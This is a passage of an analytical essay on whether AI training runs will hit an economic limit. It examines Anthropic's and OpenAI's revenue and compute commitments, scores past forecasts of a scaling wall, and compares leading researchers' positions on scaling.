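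Altman gives no measurement of this, and Hao and Merrill note that the claim is not well defined. As the head of OpenAI, he also has an interest in continued investment. Social value is also a poor guide to what a developer can earn. If a model helps find a cure for a disease, patients and drug companies may receive nearly all the benefit, while the developer is paid only for the tokens.

Raffel and Altman could both be right about different customers. Demand for models that help with recipes may be saturated, while demand for models that help with research is only beginning. We can't infer from Raffel's examples whether the rest of the market will pay for larger models.

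### What customers do

The best public data on this come from OpenAI, which sells the models. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, which it published in December 2026, tracked business users through the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's large reasoning models but only 1.4-fold for all models combined, so the large models' share of requests grew about 2.5 times. Users in technical departments relied on the large models most.

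This is evidence against the idea that businesses were already satisfied in the spring. But the study measures requests, not spending, and it does not separate the effect of better models from the effects of lower prices or changes in how the products choose a model. If a company's staff send more requests under a fixed subscription, that does not show the company would pay for a larger training run.

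OpenAI also checked whether usage grew most where the models had improved most. It grouped the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, by department and compared the gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 with the growth in each department's use of frontier models. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains would account for only about 12 per cent of the differences in usage growth. With so few departments, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the two were unrelated. A positive correlation is what we would expect if customers notice quality, but the evidence is too weak to estimate γ.

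Anthropic's accounts are better evidence because they record payments. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue over the same period. Customers who had been with the company for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. By these figures, the market has recently grown much faster than the 1.6-fold a year that could justify the growth in training costs. However, some of the increase came from better models and some from rivals' customers.

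Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left a gross profit of $13.9 billion. The $5.9 billion or more that Tom's Hardware attributes to research and internal use is 43 per cent of that profit, above the 30 per cent limit under the stopping rule with proportional value. But if the final training runs cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion, they took between 4 and 10 per cent of gross profit. Anthropic could therefore be past the stopping point or well short of it, depending on how much of its research has to grow with the final run. Timing matters too, since research spending in the first half of the year goes towards models that the company sells later to a larger market.

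Anthropic says that customers wanted more than it could supply. Each dollar it spent on serving them brought in almost $7 of revenue, yet it used most of its compute for other purposes. The next dollar of serving would probably have brought in less than the average, but Anthropic still gave up sales to do more research. Its managers must have expected a high return from better models, or feared losing customers without them.

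Growth has since slowed. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter to $16.96 billion. The earlier figures imply that it had more than doubled in the second. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to the extra compute the company bought at short notice. A single quarter does not establish a trend, and annualized revenue rose by another $10 billion in October to $81 billion.

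Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that Anthropic sold its shares in November above the price range it had first announced. Buyers at that price expect large profits eventually, but they may expect them from the whole business, including existing models, so the valuation is weak evidence of the return on the next training run.

### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

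Developers have to order most of their compute before they know how much they will sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a buyer can go bankrupt by misjudging when demand will arrive by just a year. Fast growth makes such an error dangerous. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $80 billion expects $320 billion next year and orders $160 billion of compute. If the growth comes a year late, the company still earns $80 billion but owes $160 billion for compute.

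If a company expects revenue to grow g-fold and the growth comes a year late, it can cover its compute bill only if it committed no more than 1/g of the revenue it expected. That limit is half of expected revenue for twofold growth and a tenth for tenfold growth, before the company pays its staff.

Buying too little compute also hurts a firm. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages because Anthropic's capacity had not kept up with demand, and such customers may leave for a competitor. The short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter shows another cost of ordering too late. A firm can survive these losses, but buying far too much compute can end the company. A sensible buyer will therefore order less than average expected demand would justify, so a firm may stop scaling somewhat before the point that would maximize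 expected value.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending commitments reached $900.9 billion by November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and much of it spread out to 2045. The part due in the year to September 2027 is $70.7 billion, or 87 per cent of annualized revenue at the end of October. To bring that share back down to 55 per cent, its level in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need about $129 billion of revenue in that year. It would reach that if annualized revenue kept rising by $10 billion every month.

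If revenue stopped growing instead, only about $10 billion a year would be left for everything else. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing alone took about 19 per cent of revenue. At October's revenue rate, that share would be $15 billion a year. Anthropic would therefore lose money, but it would not go bankrupt within a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the company expected the share sales to add about $85 billion.

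Anthropic can also cancel some of its orders. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end the contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. At full delivery, that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic can end most of its other large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. A one-year delay still looks manageable for Anthropic at present, but a delay of several years, or another round of orders based on rapid growth, would be much more dangerous.

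Compute commitments that a company can't cancel could also hide the economic limit for a while. Anthropic uses the same pool of compute for serving, training and research. If demand fell short, it could use the idle chips for a large training run at little cost beyond electricity and the rent it could have earned by subletting them. Weak demand might therefore make training runs grow faster for a while. Falling rental prices would be an earlier sign of trouble than a smaller training run.

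## How did earlier predictions of the limit turn out?

Forecasters have warned since at least 2018 that larger training runs would soon cost too much. Several of them started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly elevenfold a year. Growth that fast multiplies compute by a thousand in about three years, so it clearly had to end, but it was much harder to predict what would follow.

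### Running out of money

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, compared this growth with the most anyone might spend. The biggest experiment at the time trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Carey estimated that the compute had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Since compute was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

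He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Companies would then be unable to keep up with the trend from some point between early 2022 and early 2023, and the government from a little over a year later. Even if new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend would end by about 2028.

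Carey was right that the compute trend would end, but it ended long before anyone reached his spending limits. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute, far below the roughly hundredfold increase expected from the trend. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend implied an experiment costing more than $20 billion. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost about $90 million, including experiments. Carey had called his dates upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner. Growth then slowed to four- or fivefold a year, and developers kept paying for it.

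Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with Google's cloud prices in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). On their trend line, the largest training run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already.

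Their own figures suggested that it had. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,600 of these, but the trend line put the figure at 20,000. So the forecast was correct but also fairly safe.

CSET's *AI and Compute* was less accurate in its broader conclusion, that future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. Algorithms did improve quickly, but training compute kept growing fast too. Lohn and Musser gave too little weight to how cheap frontier models still were to train. They estimated that GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million, so spending could grow more than 200-fold before a training run cost $1 billion.

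They also doubted that developers could coordinate many more chips. They called this arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who questioned whether it was possible to go much beyond GPT-3. The largest system they described, Megatron-Turing, ran on 4,480 chips in 2021. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which are newer and faster chips.

### The price of a better score

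In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued that, in theory, compute has to grow at least as the fourth power of performance. Statistical error falls at best as one over the square root of the data, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If a model's parameters grow in step with its data, compute grows as the square of the data, so four times the data takes 16 times the compute.

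They then collected 1,058 research papers and found that real models did much worse than this minimum. In image classification, compute, measured by the hardware used, had grown as about the 14th power of performance. At that rate, halving the error would take about 16,000 times as much compute. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, the best model had an error rate of 11.5 per cent. They estimated that a model with a 5 per cent error rate would cost $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

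The benchmark targets have no dates, but we can see how much the prices changed when Thompson and colleagues repeated the calculation with 1,527 papers in a 2022 revision.

| Target | Estimated cost, 2020 | Estimated cost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying photographs), 5% error | $10^11 | $10^9 |
| MS COCO (locating objects in images), 30% error | $10^15 | $10^6 |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text), 2% error | $10^35 | $10^22 |

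The projected cost of reaching the MS COCO target fell by a factor of a billion in two years. This was partly because the best error rate had dropped from 46.7 to 38.7 per cent, closer to the target, but mainly because the exponent in the fitted power law had fallen from around 50 to 16. The choice of curve mattered almost as much. In the 2020 paper, an exponential curve that fitted about as well as the power law gave a cost of $10^19 for the ImageNet target instead of $10^11.

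Thompson and colleagues calculated their prices as if methods would not improve further, even though they estimated that three years of progress in methods was worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better methods alone would take about eight years to make up the 567-fold increase that the revised ImageNet target still required. They suspected that such progress helps less at the cutting edge, so eight years may be too optimistic.

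Their general warning came too early for language models, whose training costs rose for at least six more years. Their revision left out generative language models, which received most of the later spending.

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) estimated the cost of improving language models at programming, a skill that customers pay for. OpenAI had published a curve showing how often models of increasing size solved a set of programming problems. Lohn converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million, then extended the curve.

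| Training cost | Programs that solve the problem |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 64% |
| $100 million | about 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 91% |

Lohn pointed out that the record was already 94.4 per cent when he published this. A system that used GPT-4 with adaptations for programming held that record. On his curve, those adaptations raised the score more than a ten-thousandfold increase in training cost would have.

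This does not refute the projection, because Lohn was estimating what scaling alone would achieve. The projection would also be hard to confirm, since developers normally train a base model further before releasing it. But anyone who had used the table to predict how well AI would program after a billion-dollar training run would have guessed too low.

Lohn also saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger models. He pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models, which were about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. The next gap, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, was shorter, at about 880 days, and OpenAI released the very large GPT-4.5 in between. Lohn also noted that users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 25 times as often as the largest, though he acknowledged that the most capable models were not available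 there. OpenAI's business customers have since shifted towards its large models, so the downloads were a poor guide to what companies would want.

### Marcus's wall

The best-known prediction of a limit is harder to score because it contains few testable claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in *Nautilus* magazine in March 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he quotes two paragraphs from the article that he considers central and argues that events have supported them.

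He argued that scaling laws are only observations and might not hold forever. That is true, but no outcome could prove it wrong. He also argued that predicting words better is not the same as genuine comprehension. Scoring that claim would require an agreed test of comprehension. A weaker version, that loss is an incomplete guide to ability, has held up well.

If the title meant that models would soon stop improving, it was wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better than GPT-3.5 at predicting OpenAI's code, and the company's base models improved a lot again in 2026. Marcus gives the title a narrower meaning, telling Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. This claim has no deadline and is getting harder to test, because developers now combine larger pretraining runs with reinforcement learning and more inference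 compute.

In 2025 he cited Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as evidence for his view. It had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still generated a false report of an earthquake for him. The error shows that the model was unreliable, but it is weak evidence about whether scaling had stopped working. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, 15 times the compute removes only about 38 per cent of the reducible loss, so we should expect a better model that still makes mistakes.

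In a newsletter post, *five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus concedes that the essay did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, might work. He defends most of the rest, and adds that his 2023 and 2024 articles correctly predicted a price war among companies with similar models. Prices for a given level of ability have indeed fallen quickly. He also concluded that the companies had essentially no lasting advantage over rivals. That looks doubtful after Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold in a year, though a few years of growth can't settle the question.

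His 2025 article ends by warning that many AI companies will probably never make back their investments, and that investors should expect a major correction, "possibly soon". He gives no date or size for the correction, so this prediction remains open.

### Predictions that scaling would deliver more

According to Carey, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee that he expected the compute trend to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware. Carey called this bold because he estimated that companies would run out of money first. Brockman was wrong, because if compute had followed the trend line that Lohn and Musser drew, the largest run of mid-2023 would have used more than a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4.

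Carey calculated that if the same trend held, by early 2022 the largest experiment would use more compute than it takes to simulate a human brain for 18 years. His middle estimate for that simulation was 7 million petaFLOPS-days. GPT-4, which came out a year after that date, used about a thirtieth as much. Carey did not say that matching the brain simulation's compute would produce human intelligence, since that also depended on an equally efficient algorithm.

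In 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Marcus quotes him. Programs had already surpassed people at Go, so the claim only makes sense as one about general ability, and by that standard no such system had appeared by the end of 2025. He named no test, and "probably" allows for a miss, but a prediction this confident should still count against him. He seems to have assumed that general ability would grow as fast as compute.

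Other optimistic statements are as vague as Marcus's prediction of a wall. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that only scale mattered now. He listed efficiency among the things still to work on, so almost any later advance could count as evidence for his claim.

Forecasts of the cost of future training runs, such as those Dario Amodei made in 2024, are hard for outsiders to score even though they are in dollars. Outsiders would need to know which expenses the speaker meant to include and what the company eventually paid, and they lack estimates for the closed models of 2026.

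### Recurring errors

Several of these forecasters assumed that methods would stay the same. Using Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, CSET's report estimated that training a GPT-4 with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling law later that year. At its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need almost a thousand times as much compute. CSET's compute estimate was still close, because OpenAI probably used about half that estimate, but on a model with far fewer parameters. Better methods also helped to push back Villalobos and colleagues' date for running out of text.

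Assumed ceilings on spending have also held up poorly. In March 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reported that training costs for the largest models were doubling about every ten months, and called the growth in frontier training compute unsustainable (CNAS, 2024). Two years later, CNAS (2026) reported that five companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in one year, mostly on AI infrastructure. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, put spending on compute clusters by the biggest US technology companies at about 2 per cent of GDP, twice the share that Carey thought the US government could spend on a single experiment.

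The comparison is not quite fair, because these clusters run many models and serve customers for years. No publicly known training run has cost $20 billion, so Carey's ceiling for companies remains untested. He mistakenly based it on 2017 research budgets. Once companies earned money from language models, they could spend part of that revenue on the next model and raise more from investors who expected further growth.

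A single benchmark can overstate or understate a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, several inexpensive techniques can improve a trained model as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would. On Lohn's programming problems, adapting GPT-4 seemed to help as much as more than 10,000 times the training compute would. The gain was probably that large because the problems suited those adaptations, so it doesn't show that adapting models can replace scale everywhere.

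Optimists have made a similar mistake when predicting AI's effect on jobs. Marcus's essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Hinton judged the whole profession by one task, reading scans. Radiologists also do other work, so a program could beat them at reading scans without replacing them.

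Finally, forecasters tend to assume that the growth rate they have just measured will continue. Brockman expected elevenfold growth in compute to last. Carey knew that it couldn't, as did Lohn and Musser, but they still calculated when money would run out if growth stayed that fast. Slower growth can last much longer. If costs start at $10 million and rise tenfold every 1.25 years, they reach $20 billion in about four years. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, they take almost nine. Forecasts that now assume costs will keep rising 3.5-fold a year call for the same caution.

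### How much this record is worth

| Forecast | Claim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018 | The compute trend lasts five more years | Wrong |
| Carey, 2018 | Companies leave the trend by early 2023 | Right, but well before money ran out |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Progress along current lines soon becomes unsustainable | Too early for language models |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The compute trend breaks by early 2025 | Right, though it had probably broken already |
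| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Efficiency matters far more than growth in compute | Wrong so far |
| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling alone will not reach general intelligence | Unresolved |
| Lohn, 2023 | Scaling alone gives 80% on programming problems for $1 billion | Unresolved |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | Wrong |

Thompson and colleagues, Lohn and Musser, and Lohn alone all thought that costs or diminishing returns would soon turn developers away from ever-larger training runs, and all were at least too early. These three misses are only weak evidence that such forecasts are usually wrong. If half of all such forecasts were normally right, three independent ones would still all fail one time in eight. The three are also not independent, because Lohn worked on two of them, and he and Musser thank Neil Thompson for his comments on theirs.

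Timing also biases the sample. As long as scaling pays, every forecast that it would already have stopped paying is wrong. If the economic limit arrives in 2029, someone checking the record in 2028 will find only failed warnings, just as they would if the limit were decades away. Famous predictions are also a poor sample because bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones.

Counting years avoids some of these problems. Eight full years have passed since Carey wrote, with no clear sign that developers have reached the economic limit. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n years without the event, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, which here is 10 per cent. However, the early years are weak evidence, because a frontier run then cost a few million dollars and large companies could easily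 afford a bigger one. If we count from GPT-4's release in March 2023, only three full years have passed, and the estimate doubles to 20 per cent.

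## What do leading researchers disagree about?

In November 2025 Google DeepMind released its Gemini 3 model, and Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research there, wrote that there were no walls in sight. About a week later Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), said in an interview that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research. The two were addressing different questions, since Vinyals was describing how much pretraining had just improved a model and Sutskever was describing what he thought more scaling would fail to deliver.

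Public arguments about scaling tend to run four claims together:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers scale up.
2. Further scaling will keep making models more useful.
3. Scaling present methods will produce human-level ability.
4. Companies and their investors will earn back what they spend.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. A model could get better at predicting text without getting better at anything customers want. Models could become extremely useful and still lack something that people have. A company could build a human-level model and lose money on it if rivals copied it within months.

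The table covers eight of the best-known participants. Besides those already introduced, they include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs. A dash means the person takes no position on the claim in the quoted remarks.

| | Loss keeps falling | Models keep getting more useful | Present methods reach human level | Spending pays off |
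|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Until the data runs out | Yes | No | Large revenue, perhaps no profit |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Very likely within ten years | Yes, unless companies misjudge the timing |
| Vinyals | Pretraining still brings large gains | Yes | — | — |
| Pachocki | Yes, towards an unknown floor | Yes | — | — |
| LeCun | — | — | No | — |
| Hooker | Not from larger models | Yes, through reinforcement learning and inference | — | — |
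| Marcus | Perhaps not forever | — | No | Not for many companies |
| Bengio | — | Probably | — | A stall could cause a crash |

### How Sutskever's position changed

In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of internet text was not. A developer with better methods could prove him wrong about the plateau even if he was right about the coming shortage of text.

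A year later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he instead called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now going back to research, "just with big computers". He had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, so these labels are loose, and 2025 is a rough date rather than a measured break.

He said that with a hundred times the scale, models would be different "for sure", but he doubted that everything would be transformed. This view is compatible with the fall in loss that the scaling law predicts, because his doubt is about how much a lower loss would change.

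Sutskever's main reason is that models generalize much worse than people do. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks around the benchmarks they want to look good on.

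The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever clarified on X on 28 November that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. This fits the interview quite well, though The Decoder describes it as walking back his comments. It differs more from his remark to Reuters a year earlier. Gemini 3 may have influenced him, since he told Patel that Google's team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. So he and Vinyals apparently agreed on the point where they had seemed to clash.

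### Larger models and better pretraining

According to the investor Tunguz, Vinyals credited Gemini 3's gains to better pretraining and post-training, and said the step from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any Google had seen. Tunguz concludes that the scaling laws are intact. But he also states, without giving a source, that both models have a trillion parameters. If that is true, the gain did not come from a larger model, though it may have come from more data, longer training or better methods. Gemini 3 is therefore good evidence that better pretraining still improves models, but not necessarily that more scale does.

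Hooker takes the most sceptical view of larger models. In a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, she said that scaling laws are broken and that "just making the model bigger is done". She disagreed with Amodei's view that pretraining still brings gains, but allowed that some gains might remain. She predicted that nobody would make their model four times as large in the next year.

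That forecast could come true without any slowdown. If a developer divides extra compute evenly between model size and data, a model four times as large takes 16 times the compute. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so if that trend continues, models would only about double in size each year. The forecast will also be hard to check, because leading developers rarely disclose parameter counts.

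Hooker's evidence against size comes from open-weight models. In a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B had outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released a year earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, and that Aya 23 8B had outperformed BLOOM 176B. Parameter counts exaggerate the saving, though, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the cost rule, Llama 3 8B still took about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute, and nearly twice as much as BLOOM.

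Hooker also compares new small models with old large ones. These comparisons show that methods and data improved quickly, which is a good reason not to spend money on scale alone. To show that size has stopped helping, she would need to compare small and large models trained with the same methods.

OpenAI's published losses for 2026 count against Hooker's broader statement that scaling the transformer, the standard design for language models, no longer brings gains. But OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes, so she could still be right that larger models were not the main reason for the improvement.

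### Usefulness and reinforcement learning

Pachocki makes the strongest claim about the effects of lower loss. He argues in OpenAI's post that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in pretraining, and he links them to levels of loss. He says GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics.

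He concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at those levels. He forecasts further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't name any, so the forecast is hard to score. thezvi also questions the causal link. Loss and mathematical performance improved together, but so did nearly everything else about the models, including their later training. The correlation is real and useful to a forecaster, but a developer can't use it to work out how much a given fall in loss would improve a model.

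Amodei, by contrast, bases much of his confidence on reinforcement learning. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he says he still holds a hypothesis he had in 2017, the year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients. These are chiefly compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and a goal that can keep guiding the model as it grows, such as predicting the next token or succeeding at a task.

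Amodei says Anthropic sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, across many tasks besides maths contests. In the published examples he mentions, performance rises with the logarithm of training time. If that pattern holds, each gain of the same size requires multiplying training time by the same factor, perhaps ten. Amodei didn't give Anthropic's factor, so his claim is compatible with Ord's view that reinforcement learning is a very expensive way to improve a model.

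Hooker agrees with Amodei that reinforcement learning still brings good returns. She adds that it needs far less compute than pretraining, which favours inventive companies over those with the most chips. But Sutskever had heard that companies were already using more compute for it than for pretraining. Both may be partly right, since reinforcement learning took little compute when developers first used it, and Hooker may be describing smaller companies that start from someone else's base model.

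The writer Ramez Naam raises a different doubt about usefulness in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks or the forecast *AI 2027* had implied. Naam still calls the models impressive, so his dispute is with the speed of progress. Four months is a short record, but customers pay for real work, so a forecaster should give data of this kind more weight than another benchmark.

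Bengio expects AI progress to continue, although a headline about his remarks could suggest otherwise. He told The Guardian there was a "clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* opens with that warning. Near the end, it also quotes Bengio calling a stall "an unlikely scenario" and saying that continued progress is more likely, though he gave no number.

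### Can present methods reach human level?

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models is not enough to reach human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative. A language model predicts every word of a text, whereas LeCun wants a system to compress what it sees into an abstract summary, leaving out details that don't matter, and predict that summary. A robot using one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before on command. This is promising but a long way from human ability. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

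LeCun's view doesn't contradict anything that Pachocki and Vinyals said about their own models, because a language model can keep improving for years and still not become the kind of system he has in mind. Tim Dettmers also doubts that AI will reach human level, but his reason is the physical limits of computing.

Amodei and Sutskever both accept that models need vastly more data than people, but they disagree about what this means. Sutskever thinks it points to a missing principle of learning. He argues that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people still learn these skills more reliably than models do, people probably have a better way of learning.

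Amodei calls the difference a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He thinks training has to do some of the work that evolution did for people, because a model starts from random numbers. A trained model can learn quickly from the text it is given, up to about a million tokens. He also notes that GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction, did badly on other kinds of text, and that models began to generalize with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects the same to happen as developers extend reinforcement learning from maths contests to many other tasks.

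Developers are building more and more training tasks. Amodei sees this as the route to general ability, while Sutskever sees it as a possible sign that models lack that ability. Testing models on work unlike any of those tasks would help settle the disagreement. Amodei says he already sees substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he cited no figures in the interview.

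He gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributes about half of the remaining 10 per cent to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The rest reflects the possibility that AI may not master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Sutskever is also optimistic about AI. *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can. He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away, a range that includes Amodei's estimate of ten. They disagree more about methods than dates, but the disagreement matters a great deal for spending. If Sutskever is right, much of the value will go to whoever finds the missing principle,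 and that may not be the company with the largest training run.

The dispute may never be clearly settled. Developers constantly change their methods, and Sutskever admits that the line between scaling and finding a better use for compute is blurred. If human-level AI arrives through a new form of pretraining on enormous clusters, both sides could say they were right.

### Will the money come back?

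David Cahn, of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans disagree about whether AI spending can pay off without human-level AI (AGI). Landymore quotes Cahn as saying that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments now proposed for the coming decade. Evans expects AI to change advertising, search and software whether or not AGI arrives. He compared the spending with the roughly $600 billion a year that the oil and gas industry invests. That comparison has become less reassuring, because four technology companies alone now expect to spend more than that in 2026.

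Anthropic's revenue partly supports Evans, since customers already pay large sums for models that few would call human-level. But for his view to hold, they would also have to pay enough to cover commitments that keep growing.

Bengio thinks a stall in progress is unlikely but says it could cause a financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect progress to continue at its current pace. Marcus, by contrast, forecasts losses for many AI companies. Sutskever told Patel that companies could earn enormous revenue even if progress stalled, though perhaps not profits, because their products would be so similar. Marcus similarly expects a price war. Altman and Amodei argue for continued investment, although Amodei warns that ordering compute too early could bankrupt a company.

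### Reactions to OpenAI's losses

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to check its researchers' claims. Most people who responded used them to support views they already held. Raschka welcomed them as support for his belief that pretraining had not plateaued, while Ord suspected a measurement problem. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, summarized Pachocki's case as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at coming up with them. thezvi became more confident that progress was accelerating.

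None of the eight researchers announced a change of mind about scaling. Marcus and Sutskever do not appear to have replied by early December, though we can infer little from their silence. Sutskever's clarification a year earlier is still the clearest shift among the eight.

Companies did become more open. thezvi expected Anthropic to keep its figures private until 14 December, the end of the quiet period after its share sale, because releasing any number could bring legal trouble. But Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December.

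### What the speakers know and stand to gain

| | Access to unpublished results | Interest in the outcome | Record or open forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic's | Runs Anthropic | Code forecast only partly confirmed; too cautious on revenue |
| Pachocki | OpenAI's | Works for OpenAI | New abilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70: open |
| Vinyals | Google's | Works for Google | No specific forecast |
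| Sutskever | OpenAI's until 2024, now SSI's | Runs SSI | Plateau of 2024: at best temporary |
| LeCun | Meta's until 2025 | Founded AMI Labs to pursue his alternative | Underestimated what models learn from text |
| Hooker | Cohere's in the past | Runs Adaption Labs | No fourfold larger model by early 2027: open |
| Marcus | None known | Known as a critic of scaling | Right about a price war; early or vague about a wall |
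| Bengio | None known | Leads a non-profit working on AI safety | No dated forecast |

Nearly everyone's view fits their employer's plans. The people with the largest computing budgets say scaling still works, and those who founded companies on other ideas say something is missing. People also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, so this pattern doesn't show that money shaped their opinions. LeCun, for example, had argued for his approach for many years before he founded AMI Labs.

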